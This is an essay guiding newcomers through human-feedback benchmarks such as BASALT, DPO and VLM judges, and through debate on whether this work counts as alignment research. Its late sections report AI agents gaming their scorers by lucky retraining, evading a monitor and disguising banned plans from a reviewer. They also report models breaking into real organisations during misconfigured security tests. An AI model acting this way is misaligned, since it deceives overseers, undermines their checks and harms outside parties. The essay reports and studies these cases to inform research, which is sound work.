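In another experiment, workers compared clips of a walking robot on five attributes, including speed, stride and how human the movement looked. The trained agent takes a target for each attribute and can change its behaviour during a run. To test human-likeness, the researchers made three videos with different targets for it and asked five people to pick the most and least human-like. All five identified the most human-like video, and four identified the least. The test is small, but it measures a quality that has no formula, and a beginner could repeat it in an afternoon.

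Yuan and colleagues admit that they still scored their main experiments with built-in rewards, which a real application might not have. Their platform is probably more useful to a newcomer than their leaderboard, because the platform lets her collect comparisons for a behaviour she has chosen.

### Feedback from ten minutes of watching

People can also rate an agent as it learns instead of comparing clips. In an earlier study called GUIDE, 50 evaluators watched an agent learn and moved a control between −1 and 1 to show how well it was doing. Each evaluator spent five minutes on a bowling game, ten on a treasure hunt and ten on hide and seek, which gave about 21 hours of feedback in total.

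*Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) reused these recordings and collected no new feedback. It aimed to improve the reward model used after the evaluator leaves, when the agent keeps training alone for 15 minutes in bowling or 50 minutes in the other games.

GUIDE trained its reward model to predict the ratings directly. Ji and Chen argue that this goes wrong because people's standards change. An evaluator may at first praise an agent for exploring at all, but later expect it to head for the treasure. Ji and Chen found pairs of nearly identical clips, recorded at different times, that the same person had rated very differently.

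Some of this inconsistency may be reasonable. Walking into an empty corner deserves a worse rating the second time, but each clip contains only three images, so a reward model given only the clip can't distinguish a second visit from the first.

Ji and Chen therefore compare only ratings given close together. They take ten consecutive clips, which cover five seconds, and turn their ratings into 45 pairs. If two ratings differ by less than 5 percent of the scale, the pair counts as a tie. Suppose an evaluator gives three clips 0.70, 0.65 and 0.20. The scale is 2 wide, so the threshold is 0.1. The first two clips tie, and both beat the third. The reward model then trains on these pairs with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. (The 45 pairs contain no more information than the ten ratings, so this doesn't multiply the human feedback.)

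The second version of the method also combines people's judgments. It trains one reward model per evaluator, takes a vote among all 50 models on each pair of clips, and trains a new reward model on the vote shares.

The individual version beat GUIDE in all three games with the 15 evaluators who scored highest on cognitive tests, but fell slightly behind it in the treasure hunt with all 50. Voting worked well with both groups, and in the treasure hunt and hide-and-seek it beat a dense reward that experts designed from distances and the area explored.

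The agents in that last comparison received unequal amounts of human feedback. An agent trained with voting draws on feedback from 50 people, or about 500 minutes of watching for one of the longer games, while an agent in the individual version gets ten minutes. Ji and Chen also pooled everyone's data into a single reward model, which used the same human time as voting and did better on bowling but worse on the other two games.

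The games also have built-in goals. While people gave feedback, the agent received the environment's sparse reward too, and the researchers measured the results with the games' own scores. This makes *Pref-GUIDE* a good model for a project on how to use inconsistent feedback, but a weak test of whether people can communicate a goal that the environment doesn't contain.

### Five volunteers and a window

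A beginner who can't pay 100 people might copy the human study by Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*. Their idea is to start from a rough reward and let people correct it. The agent's reward is

*r*(*s*, *a*) = *r*₀(*s*, *a*) + *r*′(*s*, *a*, *r*₀),

where *r*₀ is the rough version, fixed in advance, and *r*′ is a network that learns from comparisons. The output of *r*′ always stays between −1 and 1.

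In the human study, a simulated robot arm had to open a window, and *r*₀ was minus the distance from the hand to the handle. An arm 30 centimetres away gets −0.3, and one that touches the handle gets 0, whether or not the window opens. This rough reward brings the hand to the handle, but the arm has to learn to open the window from people's comparisons.

Five volunteers answered 400 questions, in batches of 20, during the first 200,000 steps of training. At five seconds per question, that takes 33 minutes. The agent with the rough reward learned faster and succeeded more often than PEBBLE, the method B-Pref tested with simulated teachers.

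Cao and colleagues showed the volunteers how much true reward each clip had earned, as a tiebreaker for unclear pairs. They found that people often preferred the clip with the lower reward when the other looked clumsy, so the volunteers weren't simply following the numbers. But a task with no reward function would have no such numbers to show. Repeating the study with the numbers hidden would make a good first project, since it needs only a few volunteers and the answer isn't obvious.

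All their other experiments used a simulated teacher, often with 5,000 or more answers per run. In one, where the teacher answered wrongly 10 percent of the time, an existing method pressed a button in 16 percent of attempts, while the version with a rough hand-written reward succeeded in 99 percent. With 15 percent wrong answers, the success rates fell to 2 and 46 percent.

Cao and colleagues also had GPT-5 write some of the rough rewards, and one of these shows why a plausible reward still needs correcting. For a walking robot, GPT-5 added up points for speed, upright posture and height, so a robot that stands still at the right height gets half the maximum. The true reward multiplies posture by speed in a way that gives the same robot only a sixth. GPT-5 chose the right terms, but adding them rewards the robot for standing still, much like the survival bonus in Hopper.

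The only guide to running costs in the study is its hardware, four RTX 4090 graphics cards. The networks are small, with three layers of 256 units, so a single run shouldn't need all four. The software may be more of an obstacle. Cao and colleagues built on B-Pref's public code and list Python 3.8 and PyTorch 1.4, which was released in early 2020, before their graphics cards. A newcomer should get this code running on her own machine before recruiting volunteers.

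| | Yuan and colleagues | Ji and Chen | Cao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | About 100 paid workers | 50 evaluators from an earlier study | 5 volunteers |
| Feedback | 2,000 comparisons for most tasks | 5 or 10 minutes of ratings per game | 400 comparisons on one task |
| Goal built into the environment? | Yes, except for flips and human-like walking | Yes | Yes, and volunteers saw the reward |
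| Human time for one task | About 6 hours, at 10 seconds per comparison | About 4 hours for bowling, 8 for the others | About half an hour, at 5 seconds per comparison |

### Vision-language models in place of people

A newcomer can ask a vision-language model to compare the clips instead of recruiting people, even on a task with no true reward. The usefulness of this approach depends on how often the model's comparisons are correct.

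Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2025), in *Preference VLM*, used a model that converts images and text into lists of numbers. The closer an image's numbers are to those of a description such as "open the door", the higher its score. The clip with the higher total score wins. (Anyone implementing this should know that the published formula has the labels the wrong way round, so it would prefer the clip with the lower total.)

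Agents trained on these judgements alone made no meaningful progress on five robot-arm tasks. The scores were too coarse to track small movements of a hand towards a handle.

Ghosh and colleagues then asked people only about the hard cases. For each pair, the reward model being trained gives a probability *P* to the vision-language model's answer, and the system computes −log *P*. If *P* is 0.9, the result is about 0.1 and the system accepts the answer. If *P* is 0.01, the result is 4.6 and the system may assume the answer is wrong and reverse it. It sends a sample of the cases in between to a person. The vision-language model learns from the person's answers and from practice at inferring the robot's action from two successive images, a task like that of VPT's inverse dynamics model.

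With 1,000 human labels, this method matched or beat what PEBBLE did with 2,000. When the vision-language model had already adapted to a similar task, 500 were enough. Researchers often use a simulated teacher instead of a human on these robot tasks, so it is worth checking who gave the labels before planning a budget from these figures.

The reversal step can also go wrong because it assumes that the reward model is right whenever its prediction strongly contradicts a label, which may not be true early in training. Ghosh and colleagues found that filtering without human labels made the errors worse.

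General-purpose chat models can judge images too. In *VARP*, Singh, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) showed GPT-4o the last image of each of two attempts, asked it to describe how well each met the goal, and then asked which was better. The last image can't show whether the robot took a direct path or hit anything on the way, so the researchers drew the path of the robot's hand onto it, in a line that darkened from yellow over time. This made the judgements roughly 15 to 20 percent more accurate, and agents succeeded in about 70 to 80 percent of attempts, compared with less than 50 percent for standard approaches.

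The drawing works because a fixed camera can see the whole scene. A Minecraft agent's camera moves with it, so its last image may not show any of the places it has been. A map drawn from above might help, but it would need the agent's position, which BASALT's agents aren't allowed to read.

*VARP* also subtracts a term from the reward model's loss, equal to a constant times the total reward that the model gives to the agent's current behaviour. Singh and colleagues intend this to stop the model from rewarding failures, but as written, the loss falls whenever the model gives more reward to current behaviour, good or bad. They report 20 to 30 percent higher returns on walking tasks, so the term may work in practice, but a beginner who copies it should check whether the reward model starts giving high reward to poor behaviour.

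Newer models than GPT-4o probably make fewer mistakes. A beginner can estimate the error rate by labelling 200 pairs herself and checking how often the judge model's labels match hers, especially on pairs that are close in quality. She should repeat the check late in training, when the agent may have learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

### Minecraft after BASALT

BASALT is still the clearest example of a benchmark whose environment doesn't specify the goal. Its four tasks still run, since Ryu and colleagues tested Mirror and several older agents on all four in 2026, but training scripts from 2022 may not all work on a new computer. A sensible first step is to install MineRL, run the cloning baseline on FindCave and watch the videos. If that takes more than a week, a newcomer should probably choose another testbed.

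A newcomer is now unlikely to set a record on BASALT, because the best learned agent uses a video planner with 14 billion parameters. She can still study something smaller, such as whether a vision-language model trained on BEDD's comparisons predicts how people will judge a new agent. That project uses existing videos and doesn't require running Minecraft.

Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues used a different kind of Minecraft task in *AssistanceZero* (2025). An assistant has to help a person build a structure without being told what the structure is. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, so the assistant has to infer the right one from the person's actions while planning its own. In a study with human participants, the trained assistant significantly reduced the number of actions they needed to finish a building.

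Unlike a BASALT agent, this assistant has to respond to a person as she works. The goal is hidden only from the assistant, so during training the environment can use the target building to compute how much of it is finished. This gives a newcomer an exact score and a quick way to find bugs, but it restricts the project to goals that someone can specify block by block.

Other Minecraft suites offer many more tasks than BASALT, but a newcomer should check how each one decides whether an agent has succeeded. The diamond tasks count items in the inventory, so the goal is built into the environment. MCU sends a video to a vision-language model, so the goal may not be built in, but the result depends on the model used as the judge.

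### Why much of the research moved to text

Language models remove most of the practical problems that slowed BASALT entrants. A comparison needs only a prompt and two answers, which a judge can often read in a minute, about a fifth of the time a BASALT comparison took. Newcomers don't have to install or simulate a game, and a pretrained model can already write a reasonable answer.

The goal is also hard to put into a formula, since nobody can write a program that measures whether advice is tactful or an explanation suits a child. Text meets Shah's second condition too, because the same model could use the same vocabulary to pursue many other goals. Companies use human feedback to train the chatbots they sell, so the results matter to more people than results in Minecraft do.

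The method has become simpler too. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues showed how to combine reward modelling and reinforcement learning in a single step, called direct preference optimisation, or DPO. Suppose *x* is a prompt, *y* an answer, π the model in training and π₀ the original. If β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from π₀, the best possible policy satisfies

*r*(*x*, *y*) = β log(π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)) + *c*(*x*),

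where *c* depends only on the prompt. The reward of an answer is therefore determined by how much more likely the trained model is to give it than the original was, apart from a constant for each prompt. In a comparison between two answers to the same prompt, the constant cancels. Putting this into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the loss

*L* = −log σ(β[log(π(*y*₁) / π₀(*y*₁)) − log(π(*y*₂) / π₀(*y*₂))]),

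where the person preferred *y*₁, σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*)), and the prompt is left out for brevity.

Before training, π and π₀ are the same, so the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose training raises the log-probability of the preferred answer by 5 and lowers that of the other by 5. The difference between these changes is 10, which β = 0.1 scales to 1, so the loss falls to about 0.31. As in IQ-Learn, a single network provides both the policy and the reward.

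DPO needs no reinforcement learning loop or separate reward model, so far fewer things can go wrong. But a newcomer who wants to see what learning from feedback is like won't see an agent exploit a flaw in a reward model, because DPO trains the language model on a fixed set of answers rather than on new ones it generates.

### A project with a small language model

Shah and colleagues' proposal describes a virtual assistant that should ask Alice before spending her rent money on a necklace. This example suggests a project of about the right size, which is to train a small open model to ask a question when a request is unclear or risky and to carry out the request otherwise. No simple rule determines when a question is worth the interruption.

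The newcomer writes 1,000 requests, half clear and half unclear. She includes the clear ones because otherwise the model could do well by always asking for clarification. She generates two answers to each request with a one-billion-parameter model, and people choose the better one. At a minute per pair, the comparisons take about 17 hours and cost $333 at $20 an hour.

Training costs much less. If each answer and its prompt together have 500 tokens (pieces of words), the dataset contains a million. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and running the original model for comparison takes another two:

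8 × 10⁹ parameters × 10⁶ tokens = 8 × 10¹⁵ operations.

A graphics card that sustains 20 trillion operations a second would take under seven minutes to make one pass through the data. Standard training with the Adam optimiser takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, which comes to 16 GB here. The original model takes another 2 GB, and training also needs some working space. That should all fit on a 24 GB card if she processes a few answers at a time. If it doesn't, she can freeze the model and train a small set of added weights.

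To evaluate the result, people compare the old and new models' answers to requests that neither model has seen, without knowing which model wrote which answer. Detecting a 60 percent preference takes about 194 comparisons if the judges always pick a winner. At a minute each, the comparisons take a little over three hours and cost about $65.

| | BASALT waterfall project | Small language model |
|---|---|---|
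| Is the goal in the environment? | No | No |
| Human feedback for training | 10 hours | 17 hours |
| Judging old against new | About 24 hours | About 3 hours |
| Human labour | $1,554, including BEDD comparisons | About $400 |
| One training run | A couple of hours for the 2021 baseline | Minutes |

She should also test the original model with one extra line in its prompt, telling it to ask when a request is unclear. This is the equivalent of GoUp's scripts, and it might work as well as the training. If it does, the training has added little on this task, which is worth reporting. She should check the length of the answers, since judges may simply prefer longer ones.

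She could skip the 17 hours of labelling by using a public set of comparisons. In many of these sets, a larger language model made the choices instead of a person. Such sets are fine for learning the software, but a project that uses them studies how one model imitates another's choices. The difference may matter, as it did when Orsini and colleagues compared human demonstrations with machine-made ones.

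### What a reward-model benchmark can predict

A newcomer who prefers a separate reward model can compare it with others on *RewardBench 2*, which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues released in 2025. For most prompts, the reward model scores four answers and must rank the only good one highest, so guessing would succeed 25 percent of the time. The prompts cover areas such as factual accuracy, mathematics, safety and following exact instructions. Models scored about 20 points lower than on the first version.

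Malik and colleagues also found that a reward model's score predicts how well it works in best-of-*N* sampling, in which a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. The score was a less reliable guide for reinforcement learning, where reward models tended to do worse when they came from a different base model than the policy.

This difference makes sense because best-of-*N* sampling only uses the reward model to rank answers from an unchanged model, and these resemble the answers in a benchmark. Reinforcement learning keeps changing the model to produce answers with a higher reward, including strange ones that no benchmark contains.

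The benchmark is useful for ruling out bad reward models before spending money on training. To choose between two good ones, a beginner still has to train a policy with each and have people compare the results.

### The case for starting with Atari

Some people advise beginners to learn the method on Atari instead because it is simple. A standard network can learn Pong from the screen, and everyone can see who is winning. When the agent fails, a beginner can use the true score, which BASALT lacks, to tell whether the reward model or the reinforcement learning is at fault.

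This is good advice for the first week or two, when a newcomer is mainly checking that her code works. She can start with a simulated teacher and then replace it with her own judgements. At five seconds each, 2,000 comparisons take less than three hours. Yuan and colleagues released 2,000 comparisons for Pong, so she can compare her labels with those of their crowd workers.

A newcomer will learn less if she stays with Pong, because she can always check the score and never has to decide what she wants from the agent or how to tell whether she got it. Training a robot to do front flips would be a good next step. It takes about 200 comparisons and the same kind of reward model, but she has to judge the result by watching the robot.

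## Whether work on these benchmarks is alignment research

A newcomer can learn a lot about machine learning from any of these testbeds. Whether the work is also alignment research depends on whether better methods for learning from feedback would make advanced AI systems safer. Shah thinks they would. Yonatan Cale, who proposed a different kind of Minecraft experiment and debated it with Shah online, thinks researchers would learn little about the problem that matters from success on a task like MakeWaterfall.

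### What intent alignment means

Paul Christiano, whose team taught the simulated robot to do backflips, defined a system on the podcast AXRP (2021) as intent aligned if it is trying to do what people want it to do. His stereotype of a misaligned system is one that wants a lot of paperclips in the long run, while humanity wants human flourishing.

The word "trying" makes alignment a matter of intent rather than ability. If a user wants pears and her assistant buys apples because it wrongly believes she wants them, the assistant is aligned but mistaken. If it knows she wants pears but buys apples because the shop pays it a commission, it is misaligned, even if it is good at shopping.

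Shah claims that better learning from feedback improves intent alignment without solving it. If a designer can only specify an objective with a formula, the formula's mistakes carry over to the system. Demonstrations and comparisons give the designer a chance to correct them. In his newsletter, Shah connected BASALT to an argument from the book *Human Compatible*. The book argues that a system may pursue instrumental subgoals, such as gathering resources, if it treats a flawed objective as certain, because these subgoals help with almost any objective. The proposed remedy is a system that continually learns its objective from people. BASALT tests only part of that remedy, because its agents stop learning before anyone judges them.

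A BASALT score also measures intent and ability together. When a cloned agent walks past a good cliff without pouring its water, it fails because it hasn't learned to pour, not because it is pursuing some other goal. Most of the differences between entries were probably differences in ability, and GoUp won largely with scripts. So a higher score isn't evidence of better alignment unless the improvement came from learning more about what people wanted.

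### Cale's objection

Cale started from funny examples of language models playing Minecraft. When a player asked for wood, the AI chopped down the player's wooden tree house. When another asked for help staying safe, the AI tried to wall the player in. Cale likes Minecraft for much the same reason as Shah. It has no clear win condition, so an agent can play very well and still ruin the game for everyone else. In chess, it is unclear what a capable but misaligned player would be.

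Cale disagrees with Shah about the training. If people tell an agent which waterfalls are pretty, or show it examples of good and bad behaviour on a server, then those values are in its training distribution, the range of situations it has learned from. A good result shows that the agent learned what people taught it, but not that it would respect their wishes in a situation nobody had covered, which Cale thinks is the main thing worth testing. People sometimes present human feedback as a reason to hope that a far more intelligent system will understand human values and apply them in new situations. Cale isn't optimistic about that, but thinks researchers could test it.

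His experiment would have three steps:

1. Apply an alignment technique, such as training on human feedback, without using any examples from Minecraft.
2. Teach the system to play well by training it only on objective goals, such as filling a chest with gold, killing the dragon or gathering 100 villagers in one area.
3. Let it play with people, and see whether it leaves their tree houses alone and whether the game is still fun.

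The goals in the second step are hard enough that the agent has to become a strong player, but none of them requires it to understand people. Cale would avoid training on whether other players are having fun or whether a house would suit a typical person. If the agent then behaves considerately, that behavior must have carried over from elsewhere.

Shah was puzzled that Cale seemed to treat BASALT as work on capabilities. He asked what would count as building an aligned system, as opposed to checking whether a system is aligned, if using feedback to learn what people want doesn't. Cale already counted training on human feedback, which is a central method for BASALT, as an alignment technique. Shah also doubted that the experiment was feasible, because someone has to tell the system what they want, and he thought the AI systems of the time couldn't understand this in Minecraft without some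 training there. He thought the boundary was fuzzy between that training and alignment training.

Cale replied that he considered human feedback only a candidate technique. His examples of building aligned systems included expressing human values in a form machines can read, and getting an AI trained on a limited set of human preferences to generalise well beyond that set.

Both think an agent should learn from people, but they disagree about whether people will be able to give feedback on the situations that matter. If people can, better algorithms will help agents learn more from that feedback, and BASALT tests the right thing. How a system behaves without feedback matters more if it will face decisions that nobody could have demonstrated or judged beforehand. Cale's test is closer to this second case, though it can't show how to improve a technique that fails.

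The test has practical problems too. Language models' training data includes a great deal about Minecraft, so it may already include examples of considerate play. Cale conceded this and imagined games sorted into levels by how much they differ from the training data. A researcher could then report that a model trained up to level 3 still behaved well at level 6 but not at level 7. One commenter said a failure would be informative even in a familiar game, because the system would probably do worse in an unfamiliar one. Another blamed the software for the mining of wood from the tree house. Many of these agents can issue a command to mine wood without first looking at where it is, so they may never have seen that the wood was part of a house.

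A newcomer could run a smaller version with BASALT's tasks. She could collect human feedback on the cave and waterfall tasks, use goals that a program can check to teach the agent to build, and then ask judges whether the agent harms the village when it builds a house. She should compare only agents that finish a house, since an agent that does nothing also leaves the village intact.

### One task and a general system

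Another commenter objected that specifying one task is very different from specifying the goals of a general AI. Even a reward function that works 99.9 percent of the time can fail badly if a system exploits the remaining cases.

A simple model shows why rare errors matter. Suppose each option has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting far too high a score. An agent choosing among ten options will have at least one such error available about 1 percent of the time. With 1,000 options, the chance is

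1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent,

and an agent that maximises its score will choose the error whenever there is one. But an agent in Minecraft also has an enormous number of options, so this doesn't separate one task from many. The cost of the error is a better reason to treat a general system differently, since BASALT can always restore a ruined village.

Shah answered that if narrow systems could do every task and only very general ones were dangerous, he would argue hard for building only narrow ones. Others doubted that this would work, because protecting humanity from unaligned AI is a very general task, and even answering an Amazon customer's question correctly can require understanding the code behind a faulty page. If ordinary tasks need this much generality, methods that work on them should be relevant to general systems. That helps Shah's case, although four short Minecraft tasks are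 a small sample.

Critics also object that companies would do this work anyway, since a chatbot that ignores its users would embarrass them. These critics think safety researchers should study the problems that human feedback leaves unsolved. Some add that training on human feedback removes visible failures without changing what a system is optimising for. Defenders reply that researchers had to get the simple method working before they could study its failures, and that more complicated methods build on it. They expect it to fall short where people misjudge behaviour, and where the stakes are too high for good average behaviour to be enough.

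The objection is stronger now than in 2021, because training on human feedback has become routine. A newcomer who makes a reward model slightly more efficient is doing work that companies have strong reasons to do themselves. She has a stronger case for calling her work alignment research if she shows when a policy starts exploiting the reward model, or how people could notice.

### A benchmark with a hidden score

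In September 2022, Beth Barnes announced that an evaluations project at the Alignment Research Center was hiring. A commenter asked why there was no standard benchmark for value learning, which means inferring what people want from what they do, and proposed one:

1. Record people who are new to a video game and trying to get a high score. They should play badly enough that copying them gives poor results.
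2. Give the agent the recordings without the scores.
3. Let it practise, again without the score, which shouldn't appear on the screen either.
4. Measure the agent by the game's true score.

The clumsy players are important to the design because an agent that only copies them will play as badly as they do, while one that works out what they were trying to achieve can do better. In a harder version, the agent plays a second character alongside an imitation of the human player and has to raise that player's score, which it never sees.

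This design would measure over-optimisation directly. Suppose the people average 300 points. During training, the agent's true score rises to 800 and then falls to 200, while its learned reward keeps rising. The 600-point fall is the damage from pursuing the learned reward too far. The agent learned a useful reward and then exploited that reward's errors, but someone who saw only the final score of 200 might conclude that it had learned nothing.

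Drawing the same curve for BASALT would require people to judge the agent at many stages of training. Ten stages with 80 comparisons each, at $3.75 per comparison, would cost $3,000. The hidden score is free to read, but using it brings back the weaknesses of Atari as a test.

Other commenters replied that two public datasets, Atari-HEAD and CrowdPlay, already contain recordings of people playing Atari games, so only an agreed standard was missing. The project's reply was that the benchmark sounded reasonable for getting academics interested but wasn't a priority, because the problem with advanced AI was unlikely to be an inability to learn human values.

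That reply is also a challenge to BASALT. If future systems understand what people want, the remaining problem is whether they act on it, which is what "trying" refers to in Christiano's definition.

| | BASALT | Cale's experiment | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent learns from in the test game | Any feedback on the task itself | Objective goals only | Recordings of people playing |
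| Who or what scores it | People | People | The game |
| What it can detect | Whether a method conveys a goal nobody can write down | Whether alignment training from elsewhere carries over | How far the agent over-optimises what it learned |
| What it can miss | Behaviour where nobody gave feedback | Whether feedback in the game would have fixed the failure | Anything the score doesn't count |

### Agents that game their scorers

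A case from August 2026 helps show what these designs would miss. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents develop training methods to raise other models' scores on safety benchmarks. The researchers confirmed cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods, or 2.4 percent.

In 26 of these cases, the agent retrained the same model, hoping that random variation would raise its score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases, the agent wrote training data that imitated a benchmark's format and tried to get past the monitor that checked for this. In eight, it tried to mislead the reviewer of its proposal by disguising a banned plan. Some cases fall into more than one group. Only lucky retraining runs ever worked. One reached the top three on its leaderboard, using a method that was already effective.

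A typical BASALT agent only sees the game and presses keys, so it can't submit itself twice or write to a reviewer. It can exploit a reward model if training happens to reinforce that behaviour, but it doesn't plan to deceive anyone. A newcomer would therefore see the basic problem, that an agent can score well without doing what its designer wanted, but wouldn't see an agent reasoning about how to hide it.

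An automated researcher that entered BASALT on someone's behalf could easily overstate its results by making many submissions and reporting only the best. In 2021, the uncertainty in an agent's rating on one task had a standard deviation of around 0.7 points. If the errors were independent, the best of ten identical submissions would be rated about 1.1 points too high.

The second case is more serious. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, as Anadolu Agency reported. Anthropic says in its assessment that its pre-release auditing did not reveal misalignment this severe, and that it couldn't identify a single root cause. It has since added tests for these behaviours. One is a capture-the-flag task, a security exercise in which the agent must break into a practice target. The task is misconfigured so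 that it has no permitted solution.

A newcomer could borrow this idea for Minecraft. The FindCave instructions prohibit digging down from the surface to find a cave. If no cave is within reach, an agent that follows this rule will run out of time, while one that digs a hole and ends the episode there has broken the rule. The test would be informative only if the agent understands the instruction and can tell a hole from a cave, since a cloned agent might end the episode in a hole by mistake.

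### The skills that alignment researchers use

Working on BASALT may prepare someone for alignment research even if the results contribute little to it. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024), Ethan Perez, who supervises language model experiments at Anthropic and outside it, gives rough weights to the skills he looks for in collaborators. The last column compares his list with what BASALT entrants had to do.

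| Skill | Weight | Practice in BASALT |
|---|---|---|
| Implementing ideas and running experiments quickly | 45% | Limited by a slow game and slow judging |
| Getting things to work | 25% | A lot, with no score to help |
| Day-to-day direction, including the choice of metrics | 10% | A lot during development |
| Choosing important questions | 10% | Little, because the organisers chose the tasks |
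| Communicating clearly | 5% | Some, if the entrant writes up the work |
| Other, such as teamwork | 5% | Depends on the team |

Perez thinks most people can become good at these skills in 6 to 18 months of trying. He gives speed the largest weight because, in his experience, it is often unclear which reasonable idea will work, and the fifth or twentieth one tried may be the first to succeed. He recommends keeping frequent experiments under about 16 hours, so that a researcher can run one overnight and plan the next in the morning.

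Training the 2021 cloning baseline fits that pace easily, but having people judge the results doesn't. Detecting a modest improvement on the waterfall task takes about eight times as much human attention as in the small language model project. By Perez's weights, the language model project is better training for a researcher.

He also suggests that researchers start by sending 10 to 100 messages to a chatbot, then add examples to the prompt, then generate several answers and pick the best, and only then train the model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback comes last because it is slow and needs complicated code. Many BASALT entrants started near the end of this list, so they learn about training without learning how to avoid it.

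One of his tips is to have the reward model pick the best of several samples, and to look at what it picks, before running reinforcement learning. This would have suited the competition well. NotYourRL could have recorded 20 episodes of its agent and watched the ones its reward model ranked highest. If they were no better than the rest, the team would have known before training that the model's 80 percent accuracy was misleading.

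There is little evidence about what entrants did next, and no organiser seems to have published a follow-up. Ishida's entry became part of his doctoral thesis, and UniTeam's members kept publishing on their search method. Both suggest research careers, but in agents that learn from demonstrations rather than in alignment specifically. Even if many entrants had gone into alignment, they might have done so without the competition.

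### Research by automated researchers

Chen and colleagues' main result raises a harder question for newcomers, because their agents did much of what a first project involves. The agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to fix ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and compliance with jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed methods, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes at a time and shared their results.

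The score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

If a model starts at 0.4 and reaches 0.7, the method has closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed over three to five benchmarks, so a method that left any benchmark unimproved scored zero overall.

The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method outperformed theirs on all seven. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the human researchers 20 percent. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour to run, not counting the graphics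 card, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

The comparison favours the agents because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. If all 150 had been equally good, the luckiest would be about 2.6 standard deviations above its true score. But each benchmark has about 200 test examples, so this would add only about nine percentage points to the score on one of them, far too little to explain the difference on deception.

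The side effects deserve more attention. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but their check could miss a drop of up to roughly 11 to 13 points. On five of the ten failures, the model's instruction-following score fell by 9.5 to 12 points and still passed the check.

This does make a newcomer's training method less valuable if it targets a failure that a public benchmark already measures automatically. A beginner who spends a month on such a method is competing with agents that can try 150 methods in two days. Her ideas may not improve the agents' results either, since agents that began from an experienced researcher's idea did about as well as agents that chose their own. An earlier study from 2026 on Anthropic's research blog also found that agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model with only a weaker model's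 supervision.

The need for human judges partly protects BASALT, because it slows down an automated researcher as much as a beginner. A reliable automatic judge would remove that protection.

Results about what to measure have kept more of their value. Chen and colleagues think their work supports a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods. They inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand before accepting each benchmark. They also found that improvements from training a model on only one benchmark didn't generalise, so somebody has to find several good measures of the same failure. In the project on when an assistant should ask a question, the newcomer's 1,000 requests and people's judgements of the answers would therefore be worth more than her training method.

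Agents reduce the value of the practice less than the value of the results, but they change which skills are most worth practising. Implementation speed, the largest item on Perez's list, is also what agents supply most easily. A person still has to notice that a high score came from a lucky re-run, or that a safer model has become worse at following instructions. Building and debugging a small system by hand is a good way to learn to spot these problems, even if an agent could build it faster.
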